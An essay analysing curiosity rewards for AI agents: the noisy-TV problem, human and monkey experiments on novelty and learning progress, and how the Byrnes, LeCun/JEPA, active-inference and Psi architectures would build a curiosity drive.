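Suppose an agent that seeks surprise is exploring a maze, and one wall has a television that shows a random picture every second. If there are 1,000 equally likely pictures, each carries about 10 bits of surprise, however long the agent watches. The rest of the maze follows fixed rules and offers no surprise once the agent has learned them, so the agent stops exploring and watches television.

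This is the noisy-TV problem. The television stands for any source of randomness the agent can keep sampling, such as dice, a crowded street or, in an example from *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, the pattern of raindrops. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) cites 1991 work by Schmidhuber as an early source and says robust exploration around such distractions is still an open problem.

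The problem has two versions. Gray static is unpredictable in detail but looks much the same from one moment to the next, so an agent that groups similar images may soon find it familiar. A television with many channels and a remote control keeps showing pictures that look different, so it can trap an agent that seeks novelty as well as one that seeks surprise.

### A coin of unknown bias

A coin is the simplest example of a noisy TV. Suppose the agent starts out considering every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. It then gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, so either outcome carries 1 bit of surprise.

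The agent also learns something about the coin from the toss. If it comes up heads, a strong bias towards tails becomes less likely. The expected information gain is the expected surprise of the toss, 1 bit, minus the average surprise that would remain if the agent knew the bias. That remaining surprise is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands the same way, and it averages about 0.72 bits over all possible biases. The expected gain is therefore 1 − 0.72, or about 0.28 bits.

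After 49 heads and 49 tails, the agent still gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the next toss still carries 1 bit of surprise. But the agent is now almost certain that the coin is close to fair, so the expected information gain has fallen to about 0.007 bits. An agent rewarded for surprise would get as much reward from the 99th toss as from the first, while one rewarded for information gain would get almost none.

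| Quantity | First toss | 99th toss, after 49 heads and 49 tails | Screen that keeps showing new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1 bit | 1 bit | High for as long as the agent can't predict the images |
| Expected information gain | 0.28 bits | 0.007 bits | Falls, but sometimes very slowly |
| Count bonus, 1/√N | 1 | 0.14 | Stays near 1 |
| Learning progress | Not yet defined | 0 on average | 0 on average |

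The count bonus fades for the coin because the agent has seen each of its two faces about 50 times, but it doesn't fade for the screen because every image is new. The relative measure of novelty wouldn't fade even for the coin if the agent did nothing but toss it. Each face would still make up half of everything the agent saw, so its novelty would stay at 1 bit. The coin would become less rewarding only in comparison with rarer things elsewhere.

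Information gain is a safer reward than surprise, but how safe depends on which hypotheses the agent can represent. Suppose the screen picks at random from a million images and the agent tries to learn a separate probability for each. When something has K possible outcomes and the agent has observed it n times, with n much larger than K, the expected gain from the next observation is roughly (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits. For the coin, with K = 2 and n = 98, this is 0.007 bits. For the screen, the gain falls to that level only after about 100 million observations. An agent that can represent the hypothesis that the images are random would lose interest much sooner.

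Rewarding learning progress works well for a fair coin. The agent guesses wrong half the time at the start and half the time at the end, so on average it makes no progress and gets no reward. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, the agent's error rate would fall from 50% to 10%, and it would get a reward until it stopped improving. But an agent has to try something several times before it can measure any progress, so it can't use learning progress to choose what to try first. It also gets no reward for discovering that the coin is fair, since knowing this doesn't improve its guesses.

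The measurement is also noisy. If an agent compares the accuracy of its last 8 guesses about a fair coin with that of the 7 before them, the difference will typically be about 26 percentage points in either direction. Averaging over more guesses reduces this noise but makes the agent slower to notice real progress.

Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual formula may be suboptimal because it includes the sign of the change, and propose using the size of the change instead. The coin shows one reason this could help. After a single head, the agent gives heads a probability of 2/3. If the coin is fair, this prediction is worse than the original guess, and the expected surprise rises from 1 bit to about 1.08, so progress is negative even though the agent has begun to learn. Errors also rise when a familiar environment changes,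 just when there is something new to learn. The drawback is that random fluctuations no longer cancel out. With the 15 guesses above, a fair coin would appear to offer an average of about 20 percentage points of progress forever.

### People in front of a noisy TV

Most experiments can't distinguish among these quantities because, in a small and predictable environment, the same choices tend to score high on all of them. Modirshanechi and colleagues included a noisy TV in their 2025 experiment to separate them. In that experiment, people looking for money turned aside to explore new places.

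The environment had 61 states, each with its own picture. Three gray disks appeared below the picture, and clicking on one led to another picture. Three of the states were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Reaching any goal ended an episode, and participants had to complete five episodes. They saw the goal pictures beforehand, but they didn't know how many other states there were or how these were connected.

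Six states formed a path towards the goals. At each of them, one disk led a step forward and another led to one of two traps, from which the participant had to return to the start of the path. The remaining 50 states made up a random region. One disk at the fourth step of the path led to one of these 50 pictures at random. There, one disk, the same in every picture, led back to the path, and the other two led to another random picture. The software made the first disk a participant clicked at the fourth step the entrance to the region, so everybody entered it at least once.

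The path almost always ended at the same goal, since the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The experimenters randomly assigned that goal's value for each participant. People who found 2 francs there had a good reason to keep looking for the better goals, while those who found 4 francs already knew that nothing better existed.

Modirshanechi and colleagues recruited 63 people and analyzed 57: 21 who found 2 francs, 19 who found 3 and 17 who found 4. They excluded two people who hadn't finished and four they regarded as inattentive, who had taken more than three times as many actions as their group's average. But three of those four were in the 4-franc group, and they could also have been the people the new pictures distracted most. If so, excluding them makes the distraction look milder than it was.

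During the first episode, participants learned to avoid the traps and spent more and more time in the random region. In later episodes, participants who had found less money searched longer and spent a larger share of their time in that region. The 2-franc group searched for about as long in the fifth episode as in the second. Some of the 4-franc group also kept exploring the region, although they had no financial reason to.

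The participants weren't simply lost. When the experimenters later gave them a sheet of pictures and asked them to draw the connections, 30 of the 57 reconstructed the whole path from the traps to the last step before the goal. Some also linked the path to a picture from the random region that they had never reached directly from the path, so they seem to have understood how the region worked.

### Which model fits

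Modirshanechi and colleagues also ran simulated agents through the same environment, with 500 agents seeking each quantity and no reward for the money. All three groups initially found the goal faster than agents that clicked at random, with a median of 57 actions for information gain, 68 for novelty and 74 for surprise, compared with 236 for random clicking. In later episodes, agents seeking information gain spent less and less time in the random region, while those seeking novelty or surprise spent more and more. By the fifth episode, over half of the surprise seekers failed to get out within 3,000 actions.

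The novelty seekers kept going back to the random region because their measure of novelty was relative. An agent that visited all 58 non-goal states equally often would spend 86% of its time there, because the region contains 50 of those states.

The experimenters then fitted four models to the choices of two-thirds of the participants and tested them on the rest. Three models rewarded novelty, information gain or surprise in addition to money. The fourth rewarded only money, but started with optimistic estimates of future earnings. The novelty model best described most participants in all three groups, and the information-gain model came second. The novelty model correctly predicted more than 40% of clicks in the first episode and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance. It also came closest to reproducing 43 summary statistics of human behavior, such as how long people searched.

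This is good evidence that people in this task were not seeking surprise, and fairly good evidence that novelty describes them better than information gain does. The result for information gain calls for some caution, though, because the study's formula compares the agent's old and new predictions, not its beliefs about hypotheses. For the coin, this formula gives about 0.085 bits for the first toss and 0.00007 bits for the 99th, so the reward shrinks much faster than in the version above. A model with such a short-lived reward may be worse at explaining people who don't lose interest as quickly, although forgetting in the fitted models could partly offset this.

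Many participants were probably also still finding new pictures in the random region. Seeing all 50 would take about 225 random visits on average, whereas the median search in an episode took fewer than 100 actions in total. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would stay interested in a source of randomness after they knew everything it could produce.

Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their model, which has 27 adjustable parameters, as a way of summarizing the data and don't claim that the brain works like it. They compare the random region to social media, where people scroll for new videos although they have better things to do. The comparison seems apt for the 4-franc group but less apt for the 2-franc group, who had been told truthfully that better goals existed and may have hoped to find one among the new pictures.

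Xu and colleagues had already found that novelty explained people's exploration better than surprise or uncertainty did. Their 12 participants looked for a goal among ten other pictures, with traps but no random region. Clicking at random would have taken about 10,000 actions on average, but people needed only 118. Seeking novelty was also a good strategy in this environment, because people kept falling back into the traps and so the pictures they had seen least were nearest the goal.

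### Evidence for learning progress

Other experiments favor learning progress. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, analyzed data from 382 people who played an online guessing game with four families of monsters. On each turn, the player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. In three families, the monster's appearance determined the answer, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answer was random, which made it a kind of noisy TV.

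After 15 compulsory guesses with each family, players chose freely among the families for 250 turns. The experimenters told about half of them to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end. These players used 37% of their turns on the random family, well above the 25% an even split would give. The players who expected no test used 23% of their turns on it and preferred the easiest family. The instruction to learn therefore made the noisy TV problem worse, although people might expect it to help.

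Ten and colleagues then modeled each player's choices using the player's accuracy over the last 15 guesses with a family and their learning progress, calculated by comparing the earlier and later parts of those 15 guesses. A model with both measures fitted better than a model with only one for 71% of the players who expected a test and 74% of the others. Of the players whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families. Only 35% of those who mainly sought difficulty did, because they spent too long on the random family.

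This shows that changes in performance affect what people choose, but not that people generally seek progress. The average weight on learning progress was barely positive, at 0.079 in one group and 0.062 in the other, with standard deviations of more than 0.6. Many players must have had negative weights, so they tended to leave a family when they were getting better at it. Seeking progress did work well for the players who used that strategy.

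*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) studied 55 students who played hide-and-seek with three cartoon characters. A character hid behind a hedge, and the player clicked where they thought it would reappear. One character's position varied widely around a fairly stable center, another stayed close to a center that often moved, and the third was in between. Players could change characters whenever they liked and got no reward for good guesses.

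Poli and colleagues modeled what a player could have inferred so far and measured progress as the previous error minus the current one. When recent progress was one standard deviation higher, players were roughly 12% less likely to leave the character they were playing with. Novelty had no significant effect on when they left. Both novelty and expected progress affected which character they chose next, but novelty had the larger effect (odds ratios of 2.39 and 1.27, respectively). The effect of novelty diminished as the game went on.

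These results suggest that novelty helps people choose what to try and progress helps them decide how long to stay. The analysis of choices had to leave out each player's first switch to a character, because nobody can calculate expected progress for something they haven't tried. A designer who rewarded only learning progress would have the same problem.

However, an earlier experiment that Poli and colleagues describe is weak evidence against the theory. Adults could choose from 64 games of different difficulty, and their own reports of how much they were improving didn't predict which games they chose. They moved from easier games to harder ones and preferred new games. The evidence is weak because people may be poor judges of their own progress even if it influences their choices.

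### Macaques and moderate uncertainty

In 2026, Iki and colleagues gave Japanese macaques a simplified version of the same task, a hide-and-seek game, to test whether the monkeys preferred moderate uncertainty to both extremes. In one experiment, the monkeys chose between a button that moderately varied where a puppet appeared and a button that made it appear in almost the same place each time. In another, they chose between the moderate button and one that made the puppet appear anywhere on the screen.

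Because the monkeys already favored certain colors or sides, the experimenters also ran sessions in which the buttons made the same sounds but no puppet appeared. In the first experiment, the monkeys chose the moderate button 57.1% of the time with the puppet and 47.5% without it. In the second, the figures were 59.9% and 46.4%. With the puppet, the monkeys also pressed the moderate button again about twice as fast as the predictable one and about three times as fast as the highly variable one.

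This result is evidence against simple surprise seeking, because a monkey that wanted surprise should have preferred the puppet that could appear anywhere. It fits learning progress and information gain better. But the moderate button was also the only one that moved the center of the puppet's positions every five presses, so the monkeys may have liked the occasional change rather than the moderate uncertainty. The experimenters also didn't test whether the monkeys learned to predict the puppet, so they couldn't compare the monkeys' choices with their actual learning progress.

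The samples were also small, because only eight of the 11 monkeys in the first experiment and five in the second played enough for the analysis. The preference was statistically significant only when compared with sessions without a puppet. I would expect a strong drive to be easier to detect, although these were adults playing a game without rewards, and young monkeys might have been keener.

### Why the experiments disagree

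The experiments gave people different things to be curious about, and each made it easiest to detect the quantity that its experimenters found. In the guessing game, players had seen every family before they made their first free choice, so there was little novelty left to seek. Ten and colleagues point out that novelty in their task depended only on a player's own past choices, so explaining those choices by novelty is circular. In the picture maze, new images were always available, but participants had no score to show them how fast they were improving.

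The participants also had different goals. In the maze, they were looking for money, which might be in a place they hadn't seen. In hide-and-seek, the only thing to find was the pattern. People may reasonably be guided by novelty when searching for an object and by progress when practicing a skill. Modirshanechi and colleagues say it is unclear whether exploration in search of a goal has the same causes as exploration without any reward.

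Some of the disagreement may be about definitions. Modirshanechi and colleagues group learning progress with information gain, because both vanish with experience, and expect their result to hold for the whole group. But they didn't fit a model of learning progress, and it is hard to say what one would have predicted in a maze without scores. Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo note in *Quantifying Curiosity* that earlier research had typically confounded several possible causes of curiosity, including surprise and expected information gain.

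People also differ from one another, so there may be no single quantity that fits everyone best. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* warns that a group average can obscure what drives the group's members, and the widely varying weights in the guessing game suggest that this is a real problem.

Finally, most of this research comes from people testing their own ideas. The same group in Lausanne produced both of the multi-step experiments that favor novelty, and Oudeyer is one of the researchers behind the guessing game. This doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent experiment that offered both new pictures and measurable progress in the same environment would be more convincing than another experiment of either kind.

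### Why a designer might not copy people

Even if everyone agreed on what people seek, it might not be what a machine should seek. People's novelty seeking can reduce their rewards. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv in which people could choose a familiar option that won half the time or a new one from a group that won only 20% of the time. They chose the new one on more than 40% of trials. At 40%, they would win on 38% of trials instead of 50%, or about a quarter fewer wins.

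Hunger or sleep eventually interrupts a person scrolling through videos, but an agent with a novelty reward and few other drives might have nothing to interrupt its search for novelty.

Human curiosity may also be adapted to human limitations. Counting how often something has appeared is easy, but calculating information gain requires tracking many hypotheses. The simulated bird that kept returning to empty corridors needed a reward for variety because its memory was poor, and people may rely on novelty for a similar reason. A machine with better memory and more computing power could use a better measure, such as information gain.

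*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) tested which measure is best when the designer's purpose is clear. The researchers simulated agents in environments of 100 states, made of corridors and rooms, and judged them on three objectives: finding every state quickly, learning an accurate model of what each action does, and continuing to visit all the states evenly, which matters if something might change while the agent is elsewhere.

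Information gain was usually best for finding states and learning the model, and novelty was best for even coverage, but the results depended heavily on the layout. Novelty seekers were among the best at finding every state when the states formed a single line, as in the maze of Xu and colleagues, but among the worst when the path had many branches. In branching layouts, they sometimes headed for a known rare state and left nearby actions untried. They had the advantage again where many actions led back to the same dead end, because agents seeking information gain tried all of those actions.

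Agents that sought a simple form of empowerment explored poorly. They stayed where they already knew what their actions would do, because untried actions didn't seem to offer any control. Byrnes and Cannell both expect a beginner to have this difficulty.

Gruaz and colleagues then combined the two most successful quantities:

reward = α × information gain + (1 − α) × novelty

With α at 0.5, the agents came close to the best performance on all three objectives across 135 kinds of environment. This result is the best argument for a mixed reward, and it also fits the evidence that animals have more than one drive.

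These simulations don't show that mixing novelty with information gain protects an agent from a noisy TV. Their random rooms had a limited number of states, so an agent could become familiar with all of them. If the novelty part were a count bonus, an even mixture would still give a reward of about 0.5 for every new image on a screen that never ran out of them, even after the information gain had disappeared. The simulations were also small enough for an agent to keep an exact count of every state and action. In larger worlds, it has to estimate these quantities with neural networks, which can introduce new errors.

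One argument for copying the human mixture of curiosity drives is that it has produced general intelligence, which no formula that works well in a world of 100 states has done. But nobody knows that mixture well enough to copy it, and the novelty model that best fits behavior in one maze may not describe what a child does over ten years.

If the agent can represent its own uncertainty, I think the evidence supports rewarding mainly information gain, with a small reward for novelty so that the agent tries new things. Learning progress is a reasonable substitute when the agent can measure its performance on separate activities but can't easily calculate how much its beliefs have changed. Surprise alone is hard to justify unless the environment is almost free of randomness. The right proportions depend on the environment, so a developer should test them with both a source of endless new images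 and a random process such as a coin flip.

| Quantity | What the agent needs | Where it fails | Evidence in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A count or estimate of how often it has met each state | Endless new images; environments with many branches | Best fit in two multi-step searches, by Xu and colleagues and Modirshanechi and colleagues; also helps to predict what people try next in hide-and-seek |
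| Surprise | A prediction of what will follow each action | Any lasting source of randomness, even a coin | Attracts attention, but fits the multi-step searches less well than novelty |
| Information gain | Probabilities for its hypotheses, and a way to update them | Hypotheses that can't represent pure chance; gives useless facts the same credit as useful ones | Second-best fit in the maze with a random region; people also pay for early news, though mainly when more money is at stake |
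| Learning progress | A record of its errors on each activity over time | Untried activities; noisy measurements; skills that take a long time to show improvement | Ten and colleagues found that it improves predictions of what people choose, with large individual differences; Poli and colleagues found that it helps to predict when people leave |

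## Placing the drive in the design: four architectures judged

A formula such as information gain sets the size of the curiosity reward, but the designer still has to decide which signals the formula takes as input, whether it is computed after an action or while the agent is planning one, and whether anything the agent learns can change it. Four proposals for brain-inspired AI differ on these points, and some don't specify all of them.

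### What the term reads and when it runs

A curiosity reward depends on what the agent already knows. If two robots open the same kitchen cupboard, and one packed it yesterday while the other has never been in the kitchen, only the newcomer should get the reward. A reward function based only on the kitchen and the robots' movements would have to treat them alike. Byrnes calls such a function "behaviorist", and curiosity is his usual exception because it depends on something inside the agent. Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, puts human social drives in the same class as curiosity, but they are harder to build because the reward circuit has to interpret what a thought is about. A curiosity circuit can use prediction error, which is a single number, without identifying what the error was about.

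Novelty doesn't fit this classification very well. An observer could calculate the count bonus 1/√N from a log of every room a robot entered, without access to the robot's internals. Surprise, information gain and learning progress require that access, because two robots with identical logs can still make different predictions.

Surprise is computed by comparing a prediction with an observation, so it can't be computed while a robot is only imagining opening a cupboard. The usual solution in reinforcement learning is to give the reward afterwards and train the value function to predict it. Alternatively, the planner can use a quantity estimated in advance. For example, a designer could train five world models on the same experience and measure how much their predictions differ about what is behind the door. The predictions will match for a cupboard that all five have learned, and all five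 will give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, but the predictions will probably differ for a cupboard that was not in the training data.

Learning can also alter the effect of a curiosity term while its code stays the same, because the term's inputs come from a model that keeps changing. This is harmless if the inputs keep their meaning, but sometimes their meaning changes too.

### Byrnes: a hand-written term

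In Byrnes's sketch, programmers write the reward function and include a curiosity term alongside those for other drives. The curiosity term takes some signal from the world model as input. The agent's ordinary learning changes the world model, the value function and the actor, but not the reward code.

This design passes the three-part test by construction. Its curiosity term depends on what the agent knows, exists from the first step of training, and rewards useless information as readily as useful information. However, Byrnes doesn't choose among novelty, surprise, information gain and learning progress, or specify the term's weight.

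Keeping the curiosity term separate makes it easy to weaken or delete once it has served its purpose. This is useful because designers might reward an AGI for satisfying its own curiosity without ultimately wanting that, as Byrnes notes in *The alignment problem*, the tenth post of his introductory series.

Nobody has run this design, because the learning algorithm it depends on doesn't exist yet. The closest working systems, such as SENSEI, are much narrower. SENSEI, described in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), learns a world model from its own interaction and explores where that model is most uncertain. It shows that the parts can work together, but not that they would lead to general intelligence.

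### LeCun: a fixed module reading a changing model

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture for an agent that minimizes costs instead of maximizing rewards. A world model predicts the results of a sequence of actions, a cost module scores the predicted states, and an actor searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. Another module, the configurator, adjusts the others to suit the task.

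Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the two parts of the cost module. The Intrinsic Cost is hard-wired and computes the agent's immediate discomfort, like a reward function with the sign reversed. The critic learns to predict future values of the Intrinsic Cost, as a value function does. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2022) draws the Intrinsic Cost as a row of separate terms, each computed from the state s.

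Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, mainly criticises the safety of the proposal, but he also collects LeCun's specific statements about this module. Two concern curiosity. LeCun suggests that the agent could feel good "when experiencing a new situation", and that a drive such as curiosity could help "to maximize the diversity of situations with which the world model is trained". He presents both as options and gives no formula for either. He is much firmer that neither learning nor outside interference may change the module, because he wants to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behavior.

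If a designer includes the optional term, it is present before learning and lowers the cost of a new situation whether or not the situation is useful. But it may not be able to measure novelty, which depends on what the agent already knows. A kitchen that was new on Monday is familiar by Friday, even if nothing in it has moved, whereas a fixed function of s always gives the same output for the same s. No term in LeCun's slides can therefore measure novelty unless s includes a record of the agent's past or the term has a second input.

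The short-term memory in *A Path* could serve as a second input to the Intrinsic Cost. According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), it stores past states together with their costs. But in the passages Byrnes collects, the Intrinsic Cost takes only the current state or a predicted one as input, so a designer would have to connect the memory to it.

A reader of Byrnes's post raised another problem by pointing out that the module reads latent variables, the numbers with which a model internally summarises what it sees, rather than raw camera images. Byrnes replied that these variables presumably keep changing as the model learns, while the module has to stay the same. "I'm confused about how this is supposed to work," he wrote. For example, the module might treat a high value of the 17th variable as a sign of fire. If further training makes that variable represent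 the distance to the nearest person, the unchanged module will detect a fire whenever the nearest person is far away.

Another commenter suggested reading "immutable" as "learning very slowly". Developers would keep the higher levels of the world model almost unchanged within each version of the system and update them together with the Intrinsic Cost between versions. This could work, but it would make the system worse at forming new high-level concepts while in use, which is a serious drawback for an agent meant to learn about the world on its own.

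This problem affects curiosity too, though less than it affects fear of fire, because a prediction error can keep its meaning even when the meanings of the variables change. LeCun's preferred kind of world model, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts latent variables instead of pixels and measures its error as the squared distance between the predicted and actual values. If further training halved every latent value, the error would fall to a quarter, and an agent rewarded for learning progress would get a large reward although it had learned nothing. Count bonuses would also go wrong if the agent's tally listed rooms by their old latent values, because every familiar room would look new after an update.

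A designer can fix the scale of the latent variables or keep a separate, frozen network for recognising places. Either would help, but the 2022 proposal includes neither.

### What LeCun's group has built

LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his startup AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His group has produced working planners, but the papers on them don't describe a curiosity drive.

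Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train a small JEPA with 15 million parameters on recordings of images and actions, without any reward. To use it, they give the system a picture of the goal. The planner then:

1. tries out many random sequences of actions in the model;
2. measures the squared distance between each predicted final state and the goal, both in latent variables;
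3. draws new sequences that resemble the best ones, and repeats;
4. carries out the first few actions of the winning plan, looks again, and replans.

The world model doesn't change while this happens. Maes and colleagues measure surprise only to test whether the model detects physically impossible events. The agent gets no reward for surprise.

They accept training data recorded from exploratory or nearly expert behavior, provided that it covers the environment well enough. So the system doesn't need curiosity, because someone or something else has already explored. This is close to Branwen's argument that an AI can learn from other agents' experience. LeCun originally suggested curiosity as a way for an agent to collect sufficiently varied data for itself, and this approach leaves that problem unsolved.

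The more ambitious system, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), stacks up to four world models, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. It implements a hierarchy that LeCun first proposed in the 2022 paper, according to *VJEPA* (2026). The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and its predictions become subgoals for the level beneath. On a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. The cost function at every level is still a distance to a goal or subgoal.

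LeCun's planner has therefore been running for some time, but his Intrinsic Cost, including any curiosity, is still only a sketch. Neither system has a reward or cost that depends on the agent's knowledge, so both fail the first question of the three-part test.

However, the H-JEPA experiments suggest what a curiosity term could use as input. In one environment, an agent shared four rooms with a distractor that moved independently and sometimes jumped to a random place. The model's lowest level represented both positions. The higher levels kept the agent's position but gradually lost the distractor's, because it can't be predicted far ahead. A surprise reward computed at a higher level should therefore be less vulnerable to this kind of noisy TV.

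The same tendency caused a failure with recordings of real robots, where the background differed from one recording to the next. The background was easy to predict, so the model represented the scene and discarded the robot's arm. Its plans were no better than leaving the arm still. Zhang and colleagues solved this by also training the model to infer which action occurred between two consecutive states. A curiosity term based on the faulty model could not have made the robot curious about its own arm. Before relying on such a term, a designer should check that the model represents what the agent is supposed to investigate.

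### Friston: information seeking inside the objective

Active inference is a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It starts from the idea that brains minimise free energy, which is roughly how badly the brain's model accounts for what the senses report. To choose what to do, an agent calculates the *expected* free energy G of each policy π, meaning each possible sequence of actions, and favors policies for which G is low:

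G(π) = − E[log₂ Q(s | o, π) − log₂ Q(s | π)] − E[log₂ P(o | C)]

In this formula, s is the hidden state of the world and o is what the agent will observe. Q(s | π) is what the agent would believe about the state under policy π before observing o, and Q(s | o, π) is what it would believe afterwards. P(o | C) expresses the agent's preferences C as probabilities, with high values for outcomes it prefers. E is the average over everything the policy might lead to. Friston uses natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the answer in bits.

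The first average is the epistemic term, the same expected information gain as in the coin example. The second is the pragmatic term, which is largest when the agent expects to get what it prefers. Both have a minus sign, so an agent that minimises G seeks both information and preferred outcomes. The agent has no separate reward function. Food attracts it because its preferences assign a high probability to being fed.

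Suppose an agent's preferences make food eight times as probable as no food, a difference of 3 bits. One lever gives food 60% of the time. A second gives food less often but also lights a lamp that shows the result of a hidden coin toss, which has nothing to do with food and which the agent will never use. The lamp provides 1 bit of information. Each percentage point in the chance of food is worth 0.03 bits, so the agent will choose the second lever unless it lowers that chance by more than 33 points. It would choose the second lever even if that lever gave food only 30% of the time.

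The epistemic term therefore passes all three parts of the test. It depends on the agent's beliefs, it is in the formula before any learning, and it favours gaining information even when that information is useless. An agent that sought information only to make better decisions would ignore the lamp, but this one doesn't. For a designer, the term functions as a curiosity drive, even though Friston and his colleagues present information seeking as a consequence of minimising one quantity.

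Information seeking may also not follow from the theory's basic principle. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021), Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley extended ordinary free energy into the future in what they consider the most natural way, and found that the result discourages exploration. They argue that the epistemic term comes from choosing to minimise G instead. That choice is much like the decision by Byrnes's programmers to write a curiosity term, except that it also fixes the term's weight. A designer who keeps the formula can weaken curiosity only by strengthening the preferences. If food were 64 times as probable as no food, the agent would give up at most 17 points for the lamp.

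The formula doesn't predict the monkeys' preference for early news of their juice. The juice eventually reveals its own size, so both options provide 1 bit. An agent that plans as far as the juice and counts each bit once should be indifferent. Agents using simpler versions of active inference do prefer the early cue, but only because they don't update their imagined beliefs after an imagined observation and so count the same bit twice. Discounting later information would also produce the preference, but the formula above has no discount.

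The noisy TV problem also arises here in a different form. If the agent's model represents the changing picture as noise, watching it provides no information about any hidden state, and the agent loses interest. If the model represents the current picture as a hidden state, every look provides information, and the agent keeps watching. The designer's choice of hidden states therefore determines much of what the agent will be curious about.

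G as written is also about where things are, not how the world works. To learn the bias of a coin or the effect of a lever, the agent needs another epistemic term for information about the model's own parameters. Versions of the theory concerned with learning include this term, which a beginner would need more than anything else in the formula.

Researchers have run active inference, mostly in small environments. In *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015), Friston and colleagues simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze with food in one of the upper arms and a cue in the stem that showed which arm. The simulated rat checked the cue first and then went to the food. The cue helped it find the food, so an agent that could plan but had no curiosity would have done the same. Larger problems require approximations because the number of policies grows quickly. With four possible actions at each of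 ten steps, there are already 1,048,576 policies.

### Dörner and Bach: a need for certainty

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed the Psi theory to explain how needs, emotions and thinking work together. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach turned it into an AI architecture called MicroPsi, which he describes in *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* (2009). A Psi agent's needs include energy, an undamaged body, the company of others, competence and certainty.

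Each need works like a leaking tank with a target level. When the level falls below the target, the agent feels an urge, and the urges compete to control what it does next. A rise in the level produces a pleasure signal that reinforces whatever the agent was doing, while a fall produces displeasure. The certainty tank fills when the agent's expectations come true and drains when they don't, or when the agent meets something it has no expectations about.

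In this example with invented numbers, the tank's level runs from 0 to 1, and the target is 1. Each correct prediction adds 0.02, each wrong one removes 0.10, and the tank leaks 0.01 per prediction. The level stays constant if the agent is right 11 times out of 12, or about 92% of the time.

| Place | Correct predictions | Average change per prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kitchen | 99% | +0.009 | The tank fills from half to full in about 57 predictions |
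| New workshop | 60% | −0.038 | The tank falls from full to half in about 13 predictions |
| Screen with random pictures | About 0% | −0.11 | The tank falls from full to half in about 5 predictions |

As certainty falls in the workshop, the urge grows and the agent starts to investigate. Once it can predict more than 92% of what happens there, the tank begins to refill. But the agent could also refill the tank by returning to the kitchen and correctly predicting that the table will still be there. Learning something new and retreating to something familiar both satisfy the need for certainty, which is the same problem as Byrnes's dark room. In Dörner's theory, the need for competence helps determine which the agent does. Agents tend to explore when they are confident in their abilities and withdraw when they aren't.

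The Psi agent's need for certainty passes the three-part test because it compares the agent's own predictions with events, is built in from the start, and doesn't depend on whether a prediction is useful. But it is almost the opposite of novelty seeking, since a new fractal, which the monkeys went out of their way to see, would lower the agent's certainty. It is much closer to the desire for early news. It also protects the agent well from random screens, but the same mechanism could drive the agent away from any difficult subject that takes a long time to understand.

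Psi specifies how curiosity competes with other motives in more detail than Byrnes or LeCun does. It also specifies when curiosity stops, because a full tank produces no urge. The designer has to choose the rates and the rule for which predictions count. Without such a rule, an agent could stay satisfied by making thousands of trivial predictions.

Dörner's group ran Psi agents on a simulated island, where they had to find supplies and avoid damage, and compared them with people playing the same game. Bach's agents have also run mainly in simulated worlds. These experiments show that the mechanism works as intended on a small scale, but they provide no evidence about whether a need for certainty is enough to get a learner from nothing to general intelligence.

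### Language model agents and four ingredients

Amayuelas and colleagues propose a different standard, intended mainly for agents built on language models. From earlier research on artificial curiosity they take four ingredients:

- a learned component that predicts how the environment will respond;
- updates to that component during the current interaction;
- an intrinsic reward based on how much the predictions improve;
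- actions chosen with that reward in mind.

An open-ended agent also needs to choose for itself what to predict.

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language model agents mostly lack these ingredients, because a model's weights don't change while it is in use. Asking for more varied answers, or for a hundred answers instead of one, changes how developers sample from the model but teaches the model nothing new. In one training method, the model earns a "curiosity" bonus when it assigned a low probability to its own answer. A wild guess about a new material could earn this bonus even if nobody had tested the material. Other agents store notes about their failures or a library of programs that worked. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this memory is useful, but the agents never check their predictions against events, so they can't look for places where those predictions would improve.

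Amayuelas and colleagues largely concede that a language model learns within a conversation, and grant that this learning may supply the first two ingredients. But they argue that the task still determines what the agent does, and that the learning disappears when the conversation ends. They also think no change in prompting could fix either problem.

That last claim seems too strong. WorldLLM, one of their own examples of a system that meets their requirements, does so without changing the model's weights. It keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language, revises them after each observation, and chooses actions by how badly the hypotheses predict the results. A developer could get fairly close to this with a careful prompt and a file for notes. And a language model that does well on the unexplained games of ARC-AGI-3 must be learning something about each game as it plays. Amayuelas and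 colleagues accept that when the relevant processes are hidden inside a network, we should conclude that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent.

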